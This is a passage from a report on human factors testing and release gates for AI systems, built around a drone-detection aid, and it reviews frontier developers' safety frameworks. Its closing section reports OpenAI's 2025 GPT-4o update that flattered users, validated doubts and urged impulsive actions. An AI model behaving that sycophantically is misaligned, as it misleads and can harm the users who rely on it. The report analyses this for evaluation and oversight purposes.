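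Even if no participant makes the error, the true error rate could still be well above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance that none of the *n* participants makes the error. This limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/*n*.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

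A clean trial with 15 people is thus consistent with an error that nearly one user in five would make.

Testing each of 15 operators 20 times gives 300 trials, but these are not independent, because an operator who has misunderstood a symbol will misread it every time. If the correlation between one person's trials is 0.2, a standard correction divides the 300 by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, leaving the equivalent of about 62 independent trials. If no errors occur, the upper limit on the error rate is then nearly 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. The report should state both the number of operators and the number of trials.

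For a rare but grave error, the team can measure the aid's error rate and the operators' error rate separately. Suppose engineers establish from recordings that the aid marks a school bus as a military truck once in 1,000 flags. The team then shows one such flag to each of 30 operators, and all 30 reject it. The upper limit on the operators' error rate is 9.5%, so the combined rate is at most about one in 10,500 flags. An army that keeps 12 drones in the air all day, with three operators on duty at a time and each handling 480 flags every four hours, gets 8,640 flags a day. Even though no operator made an error in the trial, the team can't rule out five or six school buses a week being reported as military trucks.

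Real operators may also do worse than those in the trial, because people miss rare things more often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. A trial that crowds ten wrong flags into an hour to save time will make operators suspicious, so they will seem better at catching wrong flags than they would be in real use. Planting one or two per shift is more realistic but needs more shifts.

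If the harm is severe enough, the project should change the design so that one person's error can't cause the harm, instead of trying to prove that the human error rate is tiny. For the drones, headquarters could require a second source before anyone acts on a report. The trial is still useful because even one operator who accepts the school bus can explain what made it look right.

### Whether the operators are ready

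A successful trial shows that some people can use the system, but the army also needs enough of them to staff it every night of the year. Staffing three operator posts around the clock takes 504 hours of work a week. If each operator averages about 32 hours a week at the console after leave, sickness and training, the army needs 16 operators.

Training has to include cases where the aid is wrong, because a course in which it is always right teaches people to accept all its output. An examiner who doesn't run the course should certify people using the same measures as the trial, including both calibration rates. The chatbot trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that attending a course is not evidence of competence.

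People need separate practice at taking over from a machine. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 seconds, or 6 seconds if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Ten seconds may therefore be enough for the typical driver but not for the slowest, so testers should report the slow end of the range. They should also check how well people perform after taking over, because a person can reach the controls long before they understand the situation.

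Operators become less ready over time, and they lose some skills faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The drone operators are probably most at risk of losing their skill at searching video without boxes on it.

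Regulators deal with skill decay through currency rules, which require recent practice as well as a certificate. To carry passengers, for example, an American pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. The drone unit could use similar criteria and adjust the limits once it has its own data.

| Criterion | Evidence | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 16 certified operators, with the dates on which they leave the unit | The roster has an unfilled shift |
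| Certification | A simulator shift that meets every requirement, including unflagged vehicles | After a year, or when a change to the aid makes the test out of date |
| Taking over | A drill in which the aid fails without warning | After six months |
| Currency with the aid | Two full shifts in the past 30 days | On day 31 |
| Currency without the aid | Two hours of unaided search in the past 90 days | On day 91 |

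Someone must have the authority to take a lapsed operator off the roster, even when that means flying fewer drones. A unit that grants waivers every month needs more operators.

### How tests mislead

Trials with volunteers often create false confidence in a new system, because volunteers tend to like technology and be good at their jobs. Commanders also prefer to send their best crews when senior officers are watching. If the trial report gives the number of participants but not how they were chosen, a reviewer should ask who picked them.

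Even typical users perform unusually well when they know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies they had practised many times. The pilots responded quickly and much alike when the events came in the familiar form, but more slowly and with wide variation when the same kinds of event came as a surprise. Testers should therefore vary the timing and details of events, include sessions in which nothing goes wrong, and keep the final scenarios from the supplier.

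Novelty can make operators perform better or worse than they later will. On the first day, they may be slow because the screens are unfamiliar, or they may check every flag because the aid is new and a researcher is sitting behind them. After three weeks of good advice, they may hardly check at all. Short trials can also miss lapses in attention. In Mackworth's experiments with the dial, attention began to fail after about half an hour, just when a half-hour demonstration would end. Longer trials help, and so does planting most of the wrong flags late in a session and late in the week. If that is too expensive, the project can repeat the measurement a few months after the system enters service. The CDAO recommends evaluating users as well as the AI at that point, because people often lose engagement as the AI takes over their tasks.

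The developer may change the model after the trial. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) found that a more accurate model can make the human-AI team perform worse, because its new errors may fall where users have learned to trust it. The Department of Defense warns that test results for systems that keep learning in use describe the system only as it was when tested. The trial report should record the exact version of the model, its settings and the version of the screens that people used, so that whoever judges the gate can check whether the system awaiting approval is the one the operators tested.

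## Deciding whether to advance, and deciding again after updates

The board that decides on the drone aid should receive a two- or three-page case for it. The case should identify the version that operators tested and list each requirement with its result. It should also list the risks still open in the register, the limits on use that the project proposes, and any requirement the project wants waived. Anyone on the project who disagrees with the recommendation should be able to attach a note that the project manager cannot edit.

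The board then has four choices.

| Decision | When it fits | For the drone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | The version going forward met every threshold | Ruled out, because operators reported 41% of unflagged vehicles and the requirement is 50% |
| Advance with limits on use | The shortfall matters only in some conditions, and somebody can enforce the limit | Allow three aircraft per operator instead of four |
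| Repeat the stage | A change to the design, training or staffing could plausibly fix the shortfall | Redesign the display and run the trial again |
| Stop | No affordable change would be enough | Keep one operator per aircraft |

The second choice assumes that operators will miss fewer vehicles with three aircraft. They probably will if they miss vehicles because they are busy, but they may do no better if they have stopped looking at unflagged video. A few days in the simulator with three aircraft would show which is the case, so the board should ask for that before it accepts the limit.

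In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence accepts that some AI is too complex or unpredictable to assure, and says a project must not adopt AI where this presents too much risk. For higher-risk systems, it also wants a recorded argument for using AI over other approaches. A board that has read this argument knows what the army could use instead, so it can more easily refuse to advance the system.

### Criteria, independence and waivers

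A team that chooses its pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that it passes. Suppose operators are not good enough, but each of five independent measures has a 20% chance of looking acceptable by luck. The chance that at least one looks acceptable is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If the team had to name one measure beforehand, its chance of passing would be 20%.

In March 2021, the US Army signed an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion with Microsoft to produce augmented-reality goggles, before it had completed operational testing with soldiers. A year later, the Department of Defense's inspector general found that the Army had never defined how much acceptance by soldiers would be enough. In the 2022 operational test, most soldiers reported symptoms such as headaches, eyestrain or nausea, according to Bloomberg's account of the test report. Congress then refused to fund another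 6,900 pairs and paid for a redesign. If the results had been milder, the Army could have decided afterwards that soldiers had accepted the goggles, because it had set no threshold beforehand.

A team may have good reasons to change a criterion, for instance if the army's task changes. It should make the change before the trial, in writing, and with the agreement of someone who is not responsible for the schedule.

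People who started a project are poor judges of whether to continue it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to allocate a company's research money. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it more in the next round than students who believed somebody else had picked it. Whoever judges the human factors evidence should therefore not report to the project manager, and at least one member of the board should not have taken part in the previous approval. For large projects and those with significant ethical risk, the Ministry of Defence recommends an ethics manager and an independent means of assurance. It lets a quality or safety manager act as the ethics manager if the project can show that person is competent and independent. An outsider knows the system less well, so the project has to hand over the full results and let the outsider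 talk to the operators who took part.

A waiver lets a project advance without meeting a requirement. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* (2003) found that NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 of the shuttle's most critical items and had left over a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. It recommended moving control of waivers to an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme. JSP 936 has one clause on the subject, under which projects should plan how they will agree changes, deviations and waivers. The clause sets no expiry date for waivers, so a project should add one.

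A usable waiver for the drone aid might state that operators reported 41% of unflagged vehicles instead of the required 50%, that a second operator will search the video for ten minutes each hour in the meantime, and that a named officer approved this for 90 days. It should also specify what happens on day 91 if nobody acts. Returning the unit to one aircraft per operator by default gives the project a reason to fix the problem, whereas renewing the waiver by default in effect changes the requirement. The board should read all current waivers together, because a waiver on staffing could remove the second operator this one depends on.

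### Accountability for early decisions

After an accident, attention usually turns to the person at the controls. Uber's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The company's managers had cut the crew to one person, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company.

Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, object to a similar habit in the international debate on military AI. People have the least control over a system when it is in use and most autonomous. They have more control earlier, when they choose its purpose, design it, test it and buy it. Conn and Bode would therefore make it possible to hold people at any stage accountable if their decisions made the outcome worse. They argue that it may be unreasonable to blame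 the operator, or even the commander, if nobody trained the operator properly or the data arrived too fast to follow.

They recommend IEEE SA's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), a white paper from the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE. Both belong to the research group that wrote it. The framework has nine stages:

1. Work before development, including legal and ethical concerns and the reasons for building the system
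2. Research and development
3. Procurement
4. Testing and evaluation
5. Education, training and human-system integration
6. Political and strategic decisions
7. Operational command
8. Tactical use
9. Review, reuse or retirement

Five activities continue throughout: legal and ethical evaluation, transfers of responsibility and knowledge, training and human-system integration, testing and maintenance, and risk assessment. Transfers are the most useful of these to add to a gate, because at most gates a system passes from one group to another. If the engineers know that the drone aid fails over snow but the receiving unit does not, the record should show who was responsible for passing on that information and to whom.

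Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) argues that organisations settle the acceptable level of risk and the division of work long before engineers write code. It recommends first deciding whether to use the system at all. A gate that applies only once there is something to test comes too late to inform that decision.

Conn and Bode offer a conceptual argument and do not test it on cases. Their argument also faces the problem of hindsight that Fischhoff demonstrated, since an investigator who knows about a death can find a reckless-looking decision in a designer's file as easily as in an operator's log. The proposal depends on designers' records, and fear of blame might lead designers to write less down. Conn and Bode also acknowledge that a commercial researcher may not expect a program to end up in a weapon. A fairer rule would judge each decision by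 the evidence its maker had or should have asked for, and a dated decision paper preserves that evidence.

Accountability after the event also does little to prevent the harm. An article on industry body techUK's website (2026) argues that liability alone is not enough, and that accountability in defence and healthcare has to come from built-in oversight and continuing assurance. Technology companies have an interest in limiting their liability, but a conviction or payment does come after somebody has been hurt, whereas a named owner at an early gate can still change the design.

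### How gates fail

Auditors and inquiries tend to examine projects already in trouble, so their reports show how gates fail but not how often.

A program can advance before testing its assumptions about people. The US Navy designed its Littoral Combat Ship for a core crew of about 40, far fewer than on older warships of similar size. When the first ship sailed to Singapore in 2013, it carried ten more crew members than planned. Even so, the crew averaged about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight, according to *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. By then the Navy had ordered well over a dozen more ships. It could have tested the staffing plan at sea for several months before ordering most of them.

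A second way is to cut user testing when construction runs late. Before British Airways moved into Heathrow's Terminal 5 in March 2008, late building work left less time for trials and for staff to learn the building. On the first day, staff struggled to park, get through security and log in to the baggage system. The airline cancelled hundreds of flights over the following days, and more than 20,000 bags went astray. Its chief executive, Willie Walsh, told the House of Commons Transport Committee that the airline had compromised on testing because of the delays. User trials are easy to cut because they come last and their value isn't visible until opening day. A gate can protect them by fixing their length, so that late construction delays the opening rather than shortening the trials.

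The Ministry of Defence ordered 589 Ajax armoured vehicles for the British Army at a cost of £5.5 billion and allowed manufacture to overlap with demonstration. According to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), by December 2021 the ministry had paid £3.2 billion and received 26 vehicles, none of which it could use, because noise and vibration had put crews at risk. The ministry's health and safety review (2021) found that its acquisition system did not give safety the same weight as cost, schedule and military capability. In November 2025 the ministry declared the vehicle ready for initial operations, but it paused use within weeks after about 30 soldiers fell ill on an exercise. The minister responsible said he had received written assurances that the vehicle was safe. A decision-maker should ask for the measurements behind such an assurance, including how many soldiers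 rode in the vehicle, for how long, and how many reported symptoms.

Limits on use fail when nothing enforces them. In May 2016, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in Florida when his car hit a lorry crossing the highway. Tesla's manual restricted the steering function to roads without crossing traffic, but the car let him switch it on. The NTSB (2017) recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. If the board has approved three aircraft per operator for the drone aid, the software should block the assignment of a fourth. If a limit has to depend on a supervisor, the board should ask how often supervisors will be short of staff, and who will see the log when they exceed the limit.

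### Pressure to field faster

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to report on whether weapons work, independently of the programmes that develop them. Its director reports to both the secretary and Congress, and by law a major weapon cannot go into full-rate production until the director has reported on its operational tests. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, but left this law in place. The office had been overseeing more than 200 programmes, so each remaining staff member would have at least four to follow unless the list shrank. The office can still object to a bad test, but it is less likely to notice one, and it is hard for outsiders to count the problems it misses.

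In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. It also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The instruction on human systems integration and the directive on autonomous weapons are both department policy, so the board could in principle waive them. The argument for speed is that soldiers without a useful tool also come to harm, and 30 days may be plenty for a program that drafts routine letters. But it is very little time to find 15 or 30 representative operators, train them and run enough night shifts to measure over-reliance.

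Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that in January 2026 a new joint process replaced the Pentagon's system for approving requirements, and that the main instruction on acquisition pathways changed in April. A project that began earlier should note which process officials used to approve its thresholds, or a later team may treat the thresholds as obsolete.

The draft American standard on human readiness covers urgent purchases, which are meant to reach troops in under two years. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society expects such a project to confirm that earlier work has already completed levels 1 and 2. It considers the urgent route unsuitable for very new technology whose human limits nobody has studied. The team can condense levels 4 to 6 and test users together with the whole system at the end. Level 3, the analysis of what people must do, gets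 more emphasis because a team in a hurry has fewer chances to discover a mistake later.

### When the software keeps changing

People who approve a system at a gate assume that it will stay the same in use. Many software teams, however, work by continuous delivery, releasing small changes every few days or weeks through a largely automated process. Teams that use machine learning also repeatedly collect data from the system in use, retrain the model and release it again.

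The Ministry of Defence warns in JSP 936 that continuous delivery can be a problem for systems that people must be able to depend on, because developers are already planning and coding the next release while testers are still examining the last one. When operators find a fault in version 3, developers are already halfway through version 5, so they patch around it. This creates technical debt, a gradual loss of design quality caused by developing at speed. The longer it builds up, the more expensive it is to repair and the more likely it is to cause a failure. The ministry does not forbid continuous delivery or prescribe an alternative. Manuals and training can also fall out of step with the system, so that the manual describes version 2, the course teaches version 3, and operators pass each other tips about version 5.

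In its preliminary guidance on such projects, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society matches the readiness levels to releases. The team covers levels 1 and 2 during planning, and levels 3 to 6 by the time users get a "minimum viable product", the first version good enough to try. Level 7 goes with the first release for operational use, and level 9 with the full release after repeated improvement. The society warns that feedback in this kind of development is often subjective, so teams need to add objective tests and cover abnormal events, and that the minimum viable product may be too limited to evaluate anything safety-critical.

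Under the draft, a project that upgrades a system already at level 9 goes back to level 1, as the Army's artillery team did. The draft's example is a pilot's helmet display that gets better optics and extra information. Specialists first ask whether the extra information adds workload, then interview pilots who use the current version, and later test the new version in simulators and aircraft. This process suits an upgrade every few years, but a team that releases monthly would not finish it before the next release.

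Such a team has three options. The first is to gate every release. If a user trial takes six weeks and a release comes out every two weeks, three newer versions exist by the time the board sees the results. The unit then has to stay on an old version or accept a token trial. Gating every release works when releases are rare, or when the possible harm justifies making them rare.

The second option is to gate by the size of the change, which saves effort but allows small changes to accumulate. Suppose a release needs no review if it lowers the share of vehicles found by one percentage point or less. An aid that found 95% in January could find 87% after eight monthly releases without a review. The remedy is to compare each release with the last version operators tested, not the previous release.

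The third is to approve bounds in advance. The FDA allows this for AI in medical devices through "predetermined change control plans", and published final guidance on them in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For the drone aid, the board might approve future versions that keep the same screens, raise no more than two flags a minute for each operator, and find nearly as many vehicles in every type of terrain as the version in the trial. Any version outside those bounds would go back to the board.

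Bounds work only for things that somebody thought to measure and actually measures. A reasonable combination is to let routine releases through if they stay within bounds, reopen the decision for certain kinds of change, and repeat a user trial every year even if nothing seems to have changed.

### What should reopen a decision

| Change | Example for the drone aid | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
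| New user group | Reservists who fly one weekend a month | Training, certification and a trial with reservists |
| New task | Headquarters uses reports to choose targets, when they were meant only to guide patrols | The whole early analysis and the ethical risk assessment |
| Changed error pattern | The aid misses more vehicles under trees | The trial of unflagged vehicles, and training on the new weakness |
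| Changed interface | The queue shows the aid's most confident flags first | The error analysis and a short simulator trial |
| Retraining | Engineers add video from a desert exercise | Tests of old and new behaviour with operators involved, and a full trial if the results fall outside the bounds |
| Changed equipment or staffing | A new processor delays the video, or a shift loses an operator | Performance tests on the new equipment, and the workload calculation |

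A changed error pattern is the easiest of these to miss. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 vehicles are half hidden by trees. The old model finds 80 of those and 870 of the 900 in the open, or 95% overall. The new model finds 60 of the hidden vehicles and all 900 in the open, or 96% overall. A board that sees only the totals will approve the new model as an improvement, even though it misses twice as many of the hidden vehicles, which are the hardest for the operator to find.

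The Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update, to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one ability while learning another. Those tests would reveal the problem under the trees only if they gave separate results for each condition. The ministry also advises teams to consider access to data, algorithms and models when they write the contract, because a buyer without that access may be unable to compare two versions.

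Going back to an earlier version is an update too. Operators who have spent two months learning where the new model fails will look for failures in the wrong places when they go back to the old one, so the unit should brief them as it would for any other release.

### Monitoring people as well as the model

A system can gain new users, be used for new tasks or be run by fewer staff without a new release, so no change in version number alerts anyone. The Ministry of Defence requires in-service monitoring at an "appropriate" rate and recommends that an expert make extra checks on output that supports important or risky decisions. Each project has to decide what rate is appropriate and what to record about the operators.

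Ordinary logs can provide evidence that operators are relying too much on an aid. In the drone trial, the aid raised 480 flags a shift, of which 96 were wrong. If operators later accept 95% of flags, or 456, at least 72 of those must be wrong, because only 384 flags are right. In the trial, operators sent 14 false reports. This calculation assumes that the aid's error rate stays the same, so someone has to keep checking a sample of flags against the truth.

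A more direct method is to plant test cases. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags and notify the screener afterwards that the threat was fictional. The drone unit could plant one wrong flag in each operator's shift and intercept it before it reached headquarters. Three posts staffed around the clock in four-hour shifts would give 126 test flags a week. In the trial, operators rejected about 85% of wrong flags. A fall to 75% across the unit would be about three times the normal random variation in a week's figures, so it would show quickly. Each operator would see only about eight test flags a week, so judging one operator fairly would take months.

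The record should also include:

- vehicles that operators report without a flag, and a sample of those that everyone missed
- the number of aircraft each operator had, and how long flags waited
- changes to the aid's sensitivity and other workarounds
- near misses, and complaints from people such as the farmer with the tractor
- lapsed certificates, unfilled shifts and the number of operators who joined since the last trial

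Some of this information will come only from talking to operators. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society expects specialists to keep interviewing and observing users after a system enters service, and to record the users' workarounds. Operators will be less frank if commanders use the same records to punish them, so the unit should keep system monitoring separate from discipline, except in cases of deliberate harm.

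Each measure needs a value at which somebody has to act, and a fallback the unit has practised. For example, if the rejection rate for planted flags stays below 80% for two weeks, the shift supervisor could cut each operator to two aircraft and send the decision back to the board. The supervisor should be able to do this without asking permission, and the unit needs enough trained operators to keep flying when it happens.

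## What commercial AI developers assess before release

Large AI companies also review models before release, under rules they mostly wrote themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first of these frontier safety frameworks in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks deal with the most capable models and the worst outcomes. Each company names a few dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, tests its models for them, and describes the safeguards required if a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies whose policies have provisions on accountability, but only eight with conditions for halting development.

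### Three companies' rules

The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | A new or changed release that could plausibly reach a threshold | A regular reporting cycle, with updates on individual models in between | The first outside release of a new frontier model, and later versions with materially greater abilities |
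| Stage | Before release, and during development at the most dangerous level | Mainly models already in use | Before outside release, and before high-risk internal use for some risks |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on internal advice | Company leaders, with a trust that can request outside review | An internal governance body that the framework does not name |
| What stops a release | Safeguards that do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No general promise to stop, though the company may choose to | Remaining risk that the governance body finds unacceptable |

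OpenAI tracks three abilities in its models: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

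OpenAI's staff first run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel can ask for deeper study, recommend release or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. OpenAI's leaders appoint the panel's members for one-year terms and can decide without the panel. After the loss of *Columbia*, investigators recommended an independent authority for NASA's waivers. At OpenAI, only the board and its committee come close to that. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

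The process is stricter than many human factors gates in that uncertainty counts against the model, whereas Boeing let a doubtful assumption about pilots stand. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had reached that level, but it paused work on the model wherever that work did not meet tighter security controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

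OpenAI said that month that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages (research, use by employees and outside release), with a safety review before a model advances to the next. It also listed safety cases among the company's new processes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Two months earlier, OpenAI had called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

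Anthropic's policy changed more. Earlier versions required safeguards for each threshold before the company went further. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced much of this with published safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic (2026) has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to request outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also states that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has used that freedom to delay training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027.

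But a company without any policy is also free to pause, so that freedom is not a gate. GovAI judges the change acceptable on balance, because honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle and objects that people had based important decisions on the old promises.

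In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not rush. A fixed threshold is also of limited use if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold on automating AI research, and it called the judgement "more subjective than we would like".

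Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. For malicious use, a failed assessment blocks outside release but not further development. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the framework's governance section thin and the whole arrangement too dependent on internal judgement. The governance section is one paragraph long and does not identify the decision-makers, so an outsider could not check whether they are independent of the team that built the model.

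OpenAI and Google DeepMind both take competitors' models into account. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards, as long as it announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. An aircraft manufacturer could not make this argument, but it has some merit for malicious use, since an attacker can choose the least protected model. It doesn't apply to over-reliance, because a patient who believes a chatbot's wrong answer is no safer if another chatbot is worse.

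### What a human factors reviewer would find

OpenAI and Google DeepMind look closely at malicious use. They ask for much less evidence about people who mean no harm.

| Question at a human factors gate | What the two frameworks ask for |
|---|---|
| Could somebody use the system to cause harm deliberately? | Tests of dangerous abilities, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and monitoring |
| Do ordinary users notice when it is wrong? | No threshold |
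| Have users had the training they need? | No requirement |
| Does the deployer have enough competent staff? | No requirement |
| Can a person stop an AI agent before it does serious harm? | OpenAI lists a study with suitably expert users as possible evidence |

The last row is the closest either company comes to a human factors test. OpenAI suggests, as one safeguard, a second AI system that monitors an agent and alerts a person when the agent tries something harmful. As possible evidence that this safeguard works, OpenAI proposes studies showing that people with the relevant expertise understand the alerts and act on them in time. Uber never obtained such evidence about its safety drivers. OpenAI's proposal concerns only the most severe harms, and it appears in an appendix of examples that OpenAI does not treat as a checklist.

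OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Over-reliance usually causes smaller harms. Suppose people ask a chatbot 40 million health questions each week, and one in a million leads to an avoidable death because the user believed a wrong answer. About 2,080 people would die each year, but one at a time, and people could find bad medical advice online before chatbots existed. Developers using a framework built around catastrophes would probably never examine these deaths.

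To estimate what an attacker could achieve, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available tools. This is sensible, because underestimating an attacker is dangerous. A test for over-reliance instead needs ordinary people using the product as sold, in ordinary ways. In the British experiment with medical scenarios, stronger tests of the chatbots alone would not have revealed how badly people did with them.

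Google DeepMind describes other practices for risks outside its framework, and OpenAI says that many of its safeguards address less serious harms than those its framework covers. Developers report some of this work in the system cards they publish with their models. Someone judging a release should look in the card for a test with real users, the share of wrong answers those users accepted, and the result that would have delayed the release. A good score on written prompts is not a substitute for any of these.

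Persuasion falls between the two kinds of harm. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, but it treats this ability as a tool for people with bad intentions. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that it did not meet the criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds that argument unconvincing and would at least have kept persuasion as a research subject.

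OpenAI now handles the subject partly through its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version includes helping users make their own decisions, but that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the text. A model can therefore be released before it fully follows the spec.

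Developers pass much of the remaining responsibility to deployers through terms of use. Anthropic's usage policy requires a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations in high-risk health, legal and financial uses, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that the current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Reviewers need this authority, but the trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that they may still miss a bad recommendation.

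### Testing malicious use with people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a laboratory trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet only. The tasks were harmless but chosen to stand in for skills that matter to biological risk. Most tests of dangerous biological knowledge, by contrast, put questions to the model without involving human participants.

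Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group, so the result doesn't rule out that AI help nearly doubled the completion rate.

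The researchers later pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is consistent with no benefit, a modest benefit or a large one. Even small gains could compound across tasks. If AI raised the chance of success on each of three independent tasks by a factor of 1.4, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7. The completion figures show no such gain, but they are too small to rule it out.

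The models in the trial had done well on written biology tests, but novices who used them did not clearly do better at laboratory work. A high written score therefore does not establish that a beginner using the model can do the work. The trial is weaker evidence about today's risk, because its models dated from mid-2025. Later models may explain more clearly, interpret photographs better or catch a user's mistakes, and people have had more practice using them. The result does not set an upper limit on how much a 2026 model could help a novice, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with one.

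OpenAI's framework lists laboratory studies among the deeper investigations that its safety panel may request. These studies are slow and expensive, and developers release models often, so a company is likely to rely on evidence about an earlier model. The company should then explain why that evidence still applies, as a board would expect after an update to the drone aid.

### The update that flattered users

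On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI had changed several parts of the training. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

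OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release. In a small trial that gave users either the old version or the new one, people seemed to like the new one. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although some of its researchers were studying it. Several expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

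The company tested the model with people, but it measured whether they liked the model, not how it affected their judgement. The Army's artillery team similarly measured opinion when it counted the soldiers who found a task easy. A larger trial would only have measured the same preference more precisely. The expert testers had noticed the problem, but there was no agreement on how much their warning should count in the decision.

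The Preparedness Framework could not have detected the model's flattery either, because it assesses dangerous abilities, such as making weapons or attacking computers, and a more flattering model is not necessarily better at these. Google DeepMind's rule for later versions would also not require a new assessment if a model's manner changed but its abilities did not improve.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality would be reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery to the release process, and let volunteers try some versions early. It concluded that it should announce even small updates, since it had expected this one to be subtle.

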